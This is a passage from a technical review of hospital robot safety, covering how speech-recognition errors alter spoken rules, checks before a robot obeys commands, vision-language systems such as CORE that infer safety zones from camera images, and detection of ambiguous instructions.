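The recogniser can pass on only its best transcript or a ranked list. Suppose a nurse says "stay clear of the bed", but the recogniser scores "stay near the bed" at 0.48 and "stay clear of the bed" at 0.45. The planner can't detect the mistake from the top transcript alone. With the list, the robot can translate both candidates into constraints, find that they differ, and ask the nurse which one was meant. It doesn't need to ask when the candidates differ only in "a" and "the". Li and colleagues note that researchers also use language models to re-rank such lists. Re-ranking helps most when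 one of the candidates is nonsense, and less when a nurse might say either.

### Why word error rate misleads

The standard measure of a recogniser is its *word error rate*. An evaluator compares the transcript with a correct one written by a person and counts the substituted words $S$, the deleted words $D$ and the inserted words $I$. With $N$ words in the correct transcript,

$$\text{WER} = 100\% \cdot \frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

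*Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) points out that word error rate counts every error equally. The cleaner's rule, "Do not enter the ward until the floor is dry", has ten words. The word error rate is 10% whether the recogniser drops "not", which reverses the rule, or writes "a ward" for "the ward", which leaves its meaning unchanged.

Medical transcription shows how large this effect can be. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, added noise to recordings of 272 simulated consultations. The same language model, with the same settings, then turned each transcript into a structured note, and a second model compared the notes with a reference that doctors had checked. Steady background noise raised the word error rate by only 0.71 percentage points but nearly doubled the share of unsafe notes. In one example, the transcript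 dropped the "don't" from a patient's statement that she didn't see a rash. In another, "two hours" became "two days". That error would matter just as much in a rule about how long a robot must stay out of a ward.

In *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz et al., 2025), two clinicians rated 298 faulty transcripts of patients' remarks by how much the errors would change their understanding of the patient's condition. Word error rate tracked the ratings poorly. Measures of similarity in meaning did better, but not reliably. A language model tuned to imitate the clinicians matched their agreed ratings in 45 of 50 test cases, although the clinicians had initially agreed on only 79% of the transcripts.

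A robot allows a more direct test, because its software turns the transcript into a constraint. An evaluator could run the correct transcript and the recognised one through the same translator, with the same map, and compare the two failure sets. Call them $F$ and $\hat F$. Then

$$\text{missed} = F \setminus \hat F, \qquad \text{extra} = \hat F \setminus F$$

The missed states are those that the correct transcript forbids and the recognised one allows. The extra states are the reverse. If the recogniser drops "by the window", the robot avoids both beds, so there are extra states but no missed ones. If it turns "clear of" into "near", every state in the zone around the bed is missed. The evaluator would report how often a rule has any missed states, how often it has only extra ones, and how often it disappears. For rules in temporal logic, the evaluator could use the equivalence check from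 the translation benchmarks instead.

*Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) proposes a similar measure, a yes-or-no judgment of whether a transcript keeps enough meaning for a system to carry out the speaker's intent. Comparing failure sets also separates rules that became too strict from rules that became too loose, and only the loose ones let the robot go where the speaker forbade it. However, if the translator also misreads the correct transcript, the two failure sets can agree and both be wrong.

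### How recognisers perform on difficult speech

*Talking to Robots* (Pekarek Rosin, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) tested four speech recognisers (Whisper-large v3, CrisperWhisper, Canary-1B and Parakeet-TDT-1.1B) on eight public datasets that cover six kinds of difficulty.

| Kind of speech | Lowest word error rate | Highest word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accented | 5.9% | 10.5% |
| Specialised vocabulary | 6.7% | 11.8% |
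| Spontaneous | 17.6% | 24.4% |
| Noisy | 19.1% | 31.2% |
| Children and older people | 47.7% | 148.0% |
| Speech impairments | 86.1% | 258.5% |

An error rate can exceed 100% because speech recognisers sometimes add words that nobody said. If a person says one word and the software writes four wrong ones, it has made one substitution and three insertions, for a rate of 400%. The highest rates, from 170% to 668%, came from recordings of children with a cleft lip and palate, many of which contain a single syllable or word. Some transcripts of other recordings were strings of characters in the wrong language, most often Arabic or Korean.

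The cleft recordings count towards the averages for both age and impairment, so the table overstates how hard it is to recognise a typical older patient's speech. The dataset of people with dementia and a comparison group doing storytelling and memory tasks is a better guide, with rates between 33% and 58%. Accents caused less trouble, at least when people read from a script.

Pekarek Rosin and colleagues recommend Parakeet or Canary for robots. Parakeet seemed less prone to inventing text, but Canary invented text more often than any other model on the cleft recordings, which is a concern for a robot that has to recognise a one-word "stop". None of the datasets was recorded through a robot's own microphones. Li and colleagues mention the NAO robot, whose microphones sit near its cooling fans.

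In *Speech-to-Trajectory*, Bamani, Nissinman and colleagues (2025) measured how errors in a command's text affect the robot's path. Their system turns a command such as "Move forward five meters" directly into a path, and a test succeeds if the path ends within 10 cm of the target. They damaged the text, rather than the audio, in three ways, with 925 commands for each.

| Damage to the command | Success | Position error |
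|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 9 cm |
| One key word dropped | 90.2% | 18 cm |
| Sentence cut short | 76.3% | 35 cm |
| Another speaker's words mixed in | 61.5% | 58 cm |

The hospital robot has 65 cm to spare on each side when it drives down the middle of the 1.8 m aisle, so a sideways error of 58 cm would bring it within 7 cm of a bed. Other people's speech did the most harm, and it is common on a ward. A shortened command is dangerous in a different way, because it often still makes sense. Bamani and colleagues give the example of "Turn left at the door" being cut to "Turn left". Nothing in the shortened command indicates that words are missing, so the robot turns left at once.

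### Checks before the robot obeys

Requiring a closing word can keep a robot from acting on a command that was cut off. *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (Sangchai, Boonpun and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm whose planner receives a command only if it ends with "execute". An earlier version waited for three seconds of silence instead. The speaker can now pause as long as she likes, and a command that loses its end never reaches the planner. Background conversation is also unlikely to be taken as a command, since it rarely ends in "execute". But the planner would still receive a command that had lost a "not" from the middle.

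Sangchai and colleagues had three people speak 30 commands each and report a mean accuracy of 0.979, where accuracy is the share of correct words in each command. Scores for 29 of the commands show at least one wrong word in 10 of 87 utterances, or about one in nine. The third speaker's average is also lower than those scores imply, and the gap matches what would result if the recogniser had missed the thirtieth command entirely. With only three speakers, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.919 to 1, and the result is weak evidence about people with other accents, illnesses or masks. Each person said "stop" once. The recogniser got all three right, but one that missed a third of all stops would still do so about 30% of the time.

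Oh and colleagues' arm accepts a command only if the recogniser's confidence is above 0.9 and the text is within an *edit distance* of two from a known command. Edit distance is the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. A limit of two allows for small spelling errors, but it works only if the commands are spelled very differently. In English, "stay" is two edits from "stop", and "near" is two from "clear". Korean script writes the arm's stop word, *meomchwo*, with two characters, so software that counted those characters would accept any two-character word.

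Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*, combine several checks in one policy for controlling groups of drones. After a language model has interpreted the transcript, the software goes through these steps in order:

1. Reject the command if the drone can't carry it out in its current condition, such as a landing command for a drone on the ground.
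2. Ask the operator to repeat it if confidence is below a lower threshold.
3. If the command needs a target, report when none matches and ask when several do.
4. Ask for confirmation if the command is critical, even at high confidence.
5. Carry out any other command if confidence is above an upper threshold, and otherwise ask for confirmation.

A hospital robot could apply the third step to beds. It would then ask about the nurse's sentence if both beds were by the window.

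The language model also corrects words that sound alike, such as "drone too" for "drone two", and lowers its confidence by at least 0.1 each time. With this correction, the rate of wrongly executed critical commands fell from 0.414 to 0.153 in noisy audio and from 0.320 to 0.074 in clean audio. These rates are still far too high for commands that could bring down a drone. The test used synthetic voices, a recogniser and a language model, with no operator to answer a request for confirmation, so it didn't measure the full policy. Ameri and colleagues also deliberately corrupted some commands, so the rates aren't forecasts for real use.

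The correction step matches odd words to a short list of valid commands. "Sophie" is not a drone command, so the software can safely restore it to "show feed". But "near" makes sense in a rule about a bed, so a correction step would leave it alone. Short words were also the hardest to recognise. The recogniser often confused "zoom" with similar words but recognised "altitude" almost perfectly, even in noise.

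Reading the rule back can catch recognition errors that still produce a sensible sentence. The robot should read back the constraint rather than the transcript. If it says "Stay near the bed by the window", the nurse may mishear "near" as "clear", because the similar sounds that confused the recogniser can also confuse a listener. "I will keep one metre away from bed 2 until the end of your shift" sounds little like the original, and it also reveals the distance and end time that the software filled in. These studies do not measure how much reading rules back helps with robots, and people tend to approve rules they are shown, so some errors would probably still get through. Each read-back also takes the nurse's time.

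### Why a spoken stop is not enough

Sangchai and colleagues' robot arm halts when someone says "stop" and resumes when someone says "okay". It took 1.41 seconds on average to respond to a spoken stop. At 1 m/s, the hospital robot would travel 1.4 m in that time, most of the width of the aisle. Oh and colleagues state that all their emergency stops act within 100 milliseconds, but they measured 1.2 seconds for the spoken one, including the time to slow down. They report that the arm recognised every spoken stop, but don't say how many they tried.

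Besides being slow, a spoken stop depends on the microphone, the speech detector, the recogniser, the software that passes the message on and sometimes a network, and any of these can fail with no sign from the robot. They are most likely to fail in an emergency, when alarms are sounding and people are shouting over one another, and a person whose chest is pinned may not be able to speak. Oh and colleagues' arm therefore also has a physical button that disconnects the power, which works even if all the speech software has crashed.

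A spoken stop is still worth having, because it works from across the room when the nurse's hands are full. The robot should stop even if it is unsure it heard the command, because a false stop delays it by only a few seconds in most places, while a missed one can injure somebody. Ameri and colleagues require confirmation even for "abort", which makes sense for a drone, since aborting forces it to land or fly home. They also found that their language model confused "abort" with "suspend", which only makes the drone hover. Stopping a delivery robot is less drastic, so it should stop first and ask afterwards. The stricter check should apply to the word that starts it again. "Okay" is a poor choice for that word because people say it so often.

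### What a transcript leaves out

Even a word-perfect transcript omits stress and gesture. If the nurse stresses "window" in "Stay clear of the bed by the window", she is probably contrasting it with another bed. If she stresses "clear", she may be correcting a robot that has already come too close. The transcript is the same in both cases, and it doesn't show whether she pointed at the bed as she spoke.

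Hesitation can be a sign that the speaker is unsure. If she says "Stay clear of the, um, the bed by the window", the robot might do well to ask which bed she means. Sangchai and colleagues' recogniser removes such hesitations to make the text easier to read. Removing them can also improve a recogniser's score on the usual measure, which counts a transcribed "um" as an insertion if the reference transcript omits it. Ellis and colleagues also filtered out such sounds before comparing measures, which left 20 of their 298 faulty transcripts with no errors. Removing hesitations is sensible for medical notes, but a robot could use them to decide whether to ask a question.

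Transcription also loses urgency. A nurse who shouts "Move back!" wants the robot to act before any dialogue is finished, while one who says it calmly may be happy to confirm the command first. Along with the words, the recogniser could pass on the loudness and speed of the speech, the time of each word and the recording itself. Software that acts on loudness would make mistakes, since some people talk loudly all day. It is therefore safer to let urgency speed up a stop than to let it waive a check on movement.

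The text doesn't show whether the speaker had the authority to change the rule. "You can go past the bed now" could come from the nurse who set the rule, a visitor or a television. Software that recognises speakers would help, but it will sometimes identify the wrong person, partly because a cold or a mask can change a voice. A hospital could therefore let anyone stop the robot or add a temporary restriction, but let only staff who confirm their identity by badge lift one. A patient could then hold up a delivery by telling the robot to keep away, until a member of staff came to release it.

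## Inferring rules from what the camera sees

A porter who sees a wet-floor sign keeps off the floor around it, though nobody has typed or spoken that rule, just as he would treat a row of cones across a doorway as a closed door. A robot that only avoids collisions would treat the sign as a narrow obstacle with plenty of free floor on either side.

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, a system that infers safety rules from camera images while the robot drives. CORE starts with only a general instruction to behave safely, without a map of the building or a list of local rules. It carries each inferred rule through to the robot's motion commands, so its tests show at which steps a rule can get lost.

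### From an image to a named rule

CORE sends camera images to a vision-language model, which in the main tests was Gemma 3 27B. The prompt doesn't mention wet floors, cones or pavements. It asks the model to look for five kinds of thing: solid obstacles, objects that signal danger around them, people and things that call for a respectful distance, objects arranged as a barrier, and surfaces intended for travel. The model answers with *predicates*, each of which joins a spatial operator to an object or surface and marks a region as safe or unsafe. There are four operators:

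- **ON(floor)** covers a surface. A pavement is safe to drive on, while the grass beside it is unsafe even if the robot could physically cross it.
- **NEAR(desk)** covers a solid object that the robot could hit. Despite the name, it adds no margin.
- **AROUND(wet-floor sign)** covers an object and its surroundings.
- **BETWEEN(cone)** covers the gaps between several objects of one kind. It makes the gaps unsafe if the objects form a line, curve or perimeter that blocks the way, but not if they are scattered or the gap is a deliberate entrance.

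Choosing the right operator matters as much as spotting the object. NEAR(wet-floor sign) would only stop the robot from knocking the sign over. If cones are widely spaced in a row, AROUND would leave gaps that BETWEEN closes. The model must also write a short justification before listing any predicates.

### From pixels to a boundary on the floor

An open-vocabulary segmentation program then finds the pixels that belong to each named object or surface. For AROUND, the software enlarges the object's outline in the image with a 50-pixel brush. For BETWEEN, it draws the smallest convex outline that contains all the objects, much like a rubber band around the cones. The permitted part of the image is everything in a safe region that isn't also in an unsafe one:

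$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{safe}} = \Bigl(\bigcup_j \mathcal{I}^{\text{safe}}_j\Bigr) \setminus \Bigl(\bigcup_k \mathcal{I}^{\text{unsafe}}_k\Bigr)$$

The width in metres of a margin set in pixels depends on the distance and the camera. A 50-pixel brush adds about 25 pixels on each side, and at distance $d$ those pixels span $25\,d/f$ metres, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. For the real robot's camera, $f$ is 552, so the margin is 14 cm when the sign is 3 m away and 32 cm when it is 7 m away. The simulated camera has half the focal length, so its margins are twice as wide at the same distance.

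In the hospital room, this could decide whether the robot gets through. Suppose the sign is 0.3 m wide and stands in the middle of the 1.8 m aisle, with 0.75 m of floor on each side. A robot 0.5 m wide would fit through the 0.61 m lane left by the 14 cm margin, but not the 0.43 m lane left by the 32 cm margin. Neither margin depends on how far the water has spread.

Next, the software uses depth measurements to place the pixels on a floor map with cells 0.2 m across. Each cell keeps a running count of the safe and unsafe points that have landed in it, and the software estimates

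$$P(\text{cell is safe}) = \frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}} + n_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

The robot may use the cell if this fraction is at least 0.5. For a cell with no points, such as floor hidden behind a bed, the formula gives no value, so the designer has to choose a default.

In an example with invented but plausible counts, one cell touches the left side of the sign. At 6.5 m, the model misses the sign, and the cell gains 30 safe points. At 5 m, the model returns AROUND(wet-floor sign), and the cell gains 70 unsafe points. The safe fraction is now 30/100 = 0.30, so the cell becomes forbidden. Nearer images add more points because the cell fills more of the picture, which helps later detections outweigh an early miss.

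If the model also misses the sign at 5 m, the cell has 100 safe points and no unsafe ones. Suppose the model then finds the sign at 3.5 m, where the enlarged outline covers 160 of the cell's 200 points. The fraction of safe points falls to 140/300 = 0.47, just low enough to make the cell forbidden. This may be the last chance to mark the cell as forbidden, because CORE discards depth readings closer than 3 m.

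The permitted cells form the safe set. CORE's control barrier function $h$ is the distance from the robot to the edge of that set. The filter uses $\alpha(h) = 0.25h$, so the robot may approach the edge at up to 0.25 m/s when it is one metre away. The calculation treats the robot as a point, so for the hospital robot a designer would have to widen each forbidden region by 25 cm.

### How CORE performed

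Ravichandran and colleagues set up twelve tasks in a simulated warehouse, hospital and outdoor area, and ran each five times. In six, the ordinary controller directed the robot somewhere it shouldn't go: past a line of cones, within a metre of a working forklift, into the area around a wet-floor sign, close to a person, over a kerb or across grass. In the other six, the route was harmless and CORE had to let the robot finish it.

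| Source of the rules | Harmless tasks completed | Dangerous tasks prevented | All 60 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rules given to CORE | 100% | 96.6% | 98.3% |
| CORE's own inference | 96.6% | 93.3% | 95.0% |
| Rules fixed in advance | 93.3% | 16.6% | 55.0% |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |

Obstacle avoidance alone scores 50% without preventing any of the dangerous behaviour, because half the tasks are harmless. For the third row, a language model wrote mostly generic rules before the robot entered the environment, such as avoiding anything that indicates a hazard. A hospital's own list would surely mention wet-floor signs and might do much better. The gap between CORE and the true rules, two runs out of 60, is a better measure of how much performance is lost by inferring rules from images.

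In laboratory tests on a real four-legged robot, CORE succeeded in 26 of 30 runs (86.6%), with two failures each on the harmless and dangerous tasks. The printed failure shares are 3.9% for rules that were too strict and 9.0% for regions in the wrong place and objects that the segmentation program misidentified. These percentages don't correspond to whole runs, but the description implies one failure of the first kind and three of the second.

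A separate test used 100 images to measure only how well the models predicted the rules.

| Model and prompt | Safe regions correct | Unsafe regions correct | Time per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, full prompt | 91% | 85% | 4.1 s |
| Same, without the logic for using the operators | 90% | 80% | 4.1 s |
| Same, without the written justification | 61% | 77% | 2.8 s |
| Gemma 3 12B, full prompt | 83% | 67% | 2.2 s |
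| Qwen3-VL 30B, full prompt | 77% | 73% | 26.6 s |
| LLaVA 34B, full prompt | 49% | 56% | 6.0 s |

Without the written justification, the model responded about a third faster but became much worse at recognising where the robot could drive. The smaller Gemma model is less accurate, but it can process nearly two images in the time the larger one takes to process one. If its errors were independent, it would miss a danger in two successive images about 11% of the time, compared with 15% for the larger model on one image. But errors on successive images of the same sign are unlikely to be independent, which is also a problem for CORE's safety guarantee.

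### A guarantee that depends on detection

Under certain conditions, Ravichandran and colleagues prove, the probability that the robot ever enters an unsafe region stays at or below a limit $\delta$ chosen by the designer. The proof follows the distance $r$ to the nearest danger that the software hasn't detected, using the quantity

$$D = \frac{c}{r + \ell}$$

where $c$ and $\ell$ are positive constants. $D$ grows as the robot approaches the undetected danger and reaches its maximum, $c/\ell$, when the robot enters it. Each look at the ground ahead lowers the expected value of $D$, because a danger that has escaped several looks is more likely to be far away.

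Suppose the robot drives slowly enough, given how many looks it gets, to keep this expected value at or below a fraction $\delta - \gamma$ of the maximum and prevent it from drifting upwards. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that $D$ *ever* reaches the maximum to $\delta - \gamma$. The designer reserves the remaining risk, $\gamma$, for scenes in which the model cannot detect the danger.

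The proof needs a reliable lower limit on the detection rate at each distance within the sensing range. The robot must start outside every unsafe region, and CORE must detect each region before the robot enters it, because no filter can keep a robot out of a zone it is already in. CORE discards depth readings closer than 3 m or farther than 7 m, so it has to map the danger while the robot is between those distances. In a hospital room, a sign might first appear at 2 m as the robot rounds a curtain, which is too close for CORE to use the depth readings.

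For $\delta = 0.1$, a guarantee that at least 90% of runs are safe, Ravichandran and colleagues lowered the 85% detection rate from the image test to 75% to allow for sampling error. They assumed a top speed of 0.35 m/s and about three seconds per reply, so the robot can complete three checks in 4 m. If misses are independent, the chance of missing all three times is $0.25^3$, or about 1.6%. With the 4.4 seconds per reply they measured in the running system, the robot can complete only two checks, and the chance of missing both times is about 6%.

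However, the model may miss a faded or half-hidden sign in every image, in which case more images won't help. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that if all misses were of this kind, the guarantee would fall to 75% of runs. Their main text reserves a third of the allowed risk for such scenes, but the appendix that derives the 90% figure reserves none.

The 85% also measures only whether the model named the right rules. It leaves out errors in placing the region, which caused most of the failures on the real robot. In simulation, CORE prevented 28 of 30 dangerous runs. This is consistent with the promised 90%, but 30 runs are too few to confirm it.

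### Rules that depend on what the robot carries

A robot arm can safely move a dry sponge over a laptop, but not a cup of water. In 2024, Brunke and colleagues built an early system that infers such rules. It creates a 3D map from 50 to 200 images and labels the objects using a fixed list of categories. GPT-4o receives these labels instead of the images and is used to assess how the carried object could endanger each object in the scene. The resulting rules can forbid a spatial relationship (such as the cup being above the laptop), call for a cautious approach, or restrict rotation so that the cup stays upright.

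To forbid the space above the laptop, the software copies the laptop's measured surface points upwards, beyond the arm's reach. It then fits smooth shapes around the resulting column and uses them as control barrier functions. The upright rule is weaker, because the filter only adds a penalty for tilting the cup, which discourages rotation but doesn't rule it out.

Brunke and colleagues checked GPT-4o's rules against more than 50 reference constraints. When they asked for all the rules at once, it found 78% of the constraints, and only 29% of the rules it proposed were correct. When they asked about one pair of objects at a time, it found 99% of the constraints, and 60% of its rules were correct. The other 40% would restrict the arm unnecessarily. The researchers adjusted the prompt on this dataset until the results were good enough, so accuracy on new scenes may be lower.

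In tests on a real arm, a person steered while the filter corrected the commands. With a cup of water near a laptop and books, the arm broke at least one constraint 59% of the time without a filter, 42% of the time with a filter for collisions and other geometric limits, and never with the full filter. The system generated the rules used to measure violations, so a hazard that GPT-4o overlooked wouldn't appear in these figures. The scenes were also static apart from the object in the gripper.

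*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents AEGIS, a later system that tries to avoid unnecessary restrictions. A filter that treats every object as an obstacle may keep the arm away from the object it has to pick up. AEGIS uses a vision-language model to identify the single most critical obstacle for the current task, and applies a control barrier function only to that object. In simulated tasks with added obstacles, Hu and colleagues report that it improved collision avoidance by more than 50% and task success by nearly 10%. Their proof assumes that the model has assessed the danger correctly, and it covers only the identified obstacle, not other objects in the arm's path.

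### Rebuilding the rules after the robot has a plan

A hospital could keep a library of written safety rules and have software choose the ones that apply to each scene. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a robot arm, with a library of 93 rules for tabletop tasks. A vision-language model describes the camera image in words, and a small neural network selects the rules based on that description and the task.

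The network selected rules poorly. On 150 new combinations of task and scene, it found 37% of the rules that applied, and 40% of the rules it chose were correct. A rule can closely resemble the task without applying to the scene, and picking rules by their similarity in meaning to the task and scene did worse, at 24% and 26%.

A second vision-language model, the Safety Inspector, therefore checks the plan against the original image before the robot moves. If it rejects the plan, it rebuilds the whole list of rules, keeping those that apply, removing the others and adding any that are missing. The planner then makes a new plan from the corrected list, which the inspector also checks. After three failed inspections, the robot calls for human help.

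For the hospital robot, the selected rules might include keeping clear of the beds but not avoiding the wet floor. The inspector could detect the wet-floor sign in the image, even if the written description didn't mention it, and return both rules to the planner.

Wu and colleagues tested three inspectors on 390 cases from 30 new scenes. The best one correctly passed or rejected the plan in 97.7% of cases and recovered 98% of the missing rules. But its complete correction matched the expected one for only 67% of the failed plans it caught. The 97.7% figure counts rejecting a safe plan and passing an unsafe one as equal errors, although only the second is dangerous. The 98% figure doesn't count unnecessary rules the inspector added.

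The complete system did much worse when it started without training on the test scenes and learned from its own corrections. Across five successive groups of ten scenes, human reviewers judged the approved plan both safe and complete in 3, 4, 2, 2 and 5 scenes. With so few scenes per group, this is weak evidence of improvement, and the system still failed on half the scenes in the last group. GPT-5.5 described the scenes, wrote the plans and reviewed the corrections that the system learned from, so it could miss the same kind of hazard at all three steps.

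### What newer models can judge from images

All these systems depend on how well a vision-language model can judge physical danger. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested the leading models of September 2025 with a benchmark called ASIMOV-2.0. One part has 164 pairs of an image and a safety constraint, such as a limit on the weight a robot can lift. The model must point to the objects the robot may handle, and it violates the constraint if any point lands on a forbidden object.

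The models violated the constraint in 38.6% to 75% of cases. This rate is counted per case rather than per object, so a model that points to many objects has more chances to fail, and one that points to nothing never fails. The best models made the most errors on constraints about the shape and type of the robot's gripper. When Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics model on 200 extra examples that check each object in turn, its violation rate fell below that of every other model they tested.

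Another part compares text with video, using scenarios based on American hospital injury records. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 chose the likely injury from four options with an average accuracy of 92.3% when given written descriptions. On video, accuracy was 27% lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% lower for GPT-5, and it dropped less for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The writer of a scenario has already picked out the details that matter, but a robot has to find them in its camera images, so high scores on text are poor evidence that a model will notice the same danger on a ward.

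Google DeepMind (2026) released a newer model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, in April 2026. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, an article by the software vendor Labellerr, reports that the model improves on Gemini 3.0 Flash by 6% on text and 10% on video in tasks based on injury reports. These relative gains don't show how often the model still misses a danger. According to *ARC* (2026), the Gemini Robotics 2 release in July 2026 added another test, ASIMOV-Agentic.

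*Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) reports absolute scores for three models from 2026. Its benchmark, TouchSafeBench, simulates a robot and a person sharing indoor rooms. In one task, the model classifies the robot as moving safely, touching the surroundings or touching the person. In the other, it must warn of a collision up to about a second ahead. Each task uses 450 short clips, divided equally among three classes. The score is *macro-F1*, which penalises missed cases and false alarms and averages over the classes. The table gives results for colour images from cameras on the robot's arm and the person's head.

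| Model | Recognising contact (macro-F1) | Early warning (macro-F1) | False alarms on near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.9% | 41.1% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.8% | 48.0% | 64.0% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 49.6% | 42.3% | 34.0% |

Random guessing would score about 33%. The models' best result with any combination of cameras and depth images was 56%, while a human expert reached 74%. The models were worst at recognising contact with the surroundings, which they identified in 21% of cases on average. For the hospital robot, such contact would include scraping a bed frame. The expert also found this class hard to recognise, because no camera showed the robot's whole body.

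Depth images didn't reliably help the models, even though they contain the distances the task depends on. An overhead map of the scene greatly reduced false alarms but made the models worse at recognising contact. These results support CORE's approach of using the vision-language model only to name the hazard and its spatial relationship to the floor, and calculating distances from depth readings and a map.

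### Telling the failures apart

Several kinds of failure can lead a robot to drive across a wet floor, and each needs a different repair. An engineer can usually tell which failure occurred if the system records the model's replies, the floor map and the time of each update.

*The model didn't detect the hazard.* In one of CORE's simulated hospital runs, the model's reply listed the floor, a bin and a table and stated that there were no hazards, although the wet-floor sign was visible in the image. The model found the sign in the other four runs of that task. An object missing from the reply can't be added to the map, however accurate the depth camera is. Checking another view or using a second model may reveal the object, unless that check fails for the same reason.

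*The model detected the sign but drew the wrong conclusion.* The log would then contain the sign with an unsuitable predicate, such as NEAR instead of AROUND. Jindal and colleagues describe a similar failure, in which a model had to point to items that a robot could touch without handling anything hot from friction. It correctly identified a glowing, smoking section of rope as the thing to avoid, and then pointed to it. A sharper image would not have prevented this error, but better instructions or training might have. After extra training, the same model pointed to safe objects.

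*The region is in the wrong place.* The vision-language model's reply is correct, and the error is visible only by comparing the map with the room. To isolate this failure, an engineer can run the system again with the true rules. CORE still failed once in simulation when given the true rules, so the vision-language model couldn't have caused that failure. On the real robot, depth readings were noisy and sparse, and CORE had to fill them in with estimates from another neural network. Better depth sensing and camera calibration would help more with this kind of error than a better language model.

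*The right rule arrived too late.* Timestamps in the log show this failure, because the correct region appears only after the robot has entered it. A single missed image can cause it. In both simulated runs that CORE failed because of faulty inference, later replies contained the right rule but came too late to stop the robot. At 0.35 m/s, the robot travels about 1.5 m while it waits for a reply. It could drive more slowly where it can't see far, or wait at the door of each new room until the first reply arrives.

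*The system restricted a harmless scene.* On the real robot, one overly strict rule blocked a safe route, and the model's reply would show the unnecessary restriction. In simulation, errors in the depth data put nonexistent obstacles on the map, so the robot also stopped, but the reply gave no reason for it. A wet-floor sign can cause an unnecessary restriction even if the software works correctly. If a cleaner forgets to remove the sign after the floor dries, a robot that relies on the sign alone will keep avoiding dry floor, even if a nurse has just said that the way is clear.

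## Finding the object or place a rule refers to

CORE's rules cover every wet-floor sign in view, so the software doesn't have to choose between them. But the nurse's rule protects one bed. Before the robot can draw a zone around it, the software has to work out which object she meant and whether her words fit only one.

### From a phrase to a count

*3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* presents AmbiVer, a system that checks whether an instruction has a single meaning in a given room. It starts from a video of the room with known camera positions and works in four steps:

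1. A grammar program splits the instruction into an action, a target, attributes and relations. In the nurse's sentence, the target is "bed" and the relation is "by the window".
2. An open-vocabulary detector searches about 100 frames, taken from different positions, and draws a box around everything that matches the target.
3. The software merges boxes that appear to show the same object and keeps up to six objects.
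4. A vision-language model receives the instruction, the best picture of each object and a top-down view of the room. It decides whether more than one meaning remains and can propose a question for the user.

The camera records the same bed many times, so the software merges boxes from different frames that show the same object. It draws a line of sight from each camera position through the box seen from there. Two boxes count as one object if the lines pass within 0.3 m of each other, the angle between them is 60° or less, and the smaller box has more than a fifth of the larger one's area. When the researchers removed this step, accuracy fell from 66.2% to 58.6%, because the model treated several pictures of one object as several objects and flagged ambiguities that didn't exist.

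The same three conditions can merge two different beds. Suppose the beds are 0.9 m wide, so their centres are 2.7 m apart across the aisle. The robot photographs them from 4 m away, at two points a metre apart. The line from the right-hand point to the left bed crosses the line from the left-hand point to the right bed about a metre in front of the robot, at an angle of 50°. The beds look about the same size, so all three conditions hold and the count drops to one. A depth reading would prevent this mistake by showing that there is no bed where the lines cross.

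The number of matches should determine what the robot does next, and keep-away rules need different handling from fetch requests. If the software finds no match, a robot told to fetch something stops, but a robot told to keep away from something adds nothing to its failure set and drives on as if the nurse had given no rule. The software should therefore keep the rule on record as unresolved while the robot looks from another position or reports the problem.

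If the search finds only one match for "the bed", the robot can use it, provided that the camera has covered the whole room. Otherwise there may be another bed behind a curtain.

If the robot finds several matching objects, it has to choose which one to fetch, but when told to keep away, it can avoid all of them as long as a route remains. In the hospital room, a wide margin around both beds blocks the aisle, so the robot has to find out which bed the nurse meant or give up the route.

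AmbiVer takes about 7.5 seconds per instruction on a powerful desktop graphics card, and the detector accounts for two-thirds of that. A robot moving at 0.5 m/s would cover almost 4 m in that time, so it should finish the check before it enters the aisle.

### How often software notices the ambiguity

The researchers tested AmbiVer on Ambi3D, a benchmark they built from 22,081 instructions in 703 scanned indoor scenes. People labelled 10,480 of the instructions unambiguous and 11,601 ambiguous. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* sorts the ambiguous ones into four types:

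- *Instance ambiguity* (5,333 instructions): the instruction names only a category, and the room contains several examples. "The bed" has this problem in a room with two beds.
- *Attribute ambiguity* (2,216): a subjective or relative adjective could fit several objects, as in "the comfortable couch".
- *Spatial ambiguity* (1,750): the answer depends on where the observer stands, as with "to the left of the table".
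- *Action ambiguity* (2,302): the object is clear, but the verb has conflicting readings. "Adjust the pillow" could mean fluffing it, straightening it or moving it aside.

Human experts also wrote instructions that look ambiguous but include a phrase that identifies the object, such as "the chair by the window" in a room full of chairs. The nurse's sentence has the same form. If only one bed is by the window, software that flags an instruction whenever the room contains several objects of the kind it names would question her unnecessarily.

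The table shows results for models that had no training on the benchmark. The second column combines the published results for the four types.

| Model | Ambiguous instructions flagged | Instance ambiguity flagged | Clear instructions wrongly flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbiVer | 64.8% | 53.6% | 32.3% | 66.2% |
| LLaVA-3D | 73.2% | 59.6% | 45.7% | 64.2% |
| LLaVA-Video | 91.6% | 90.4% | 79.5% | 57.9% |
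| Qwen3-VL | 37.4% | 27.5% | 21.8% | 56.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 2.8% | 3.1% | 1.6% | 48.1% |

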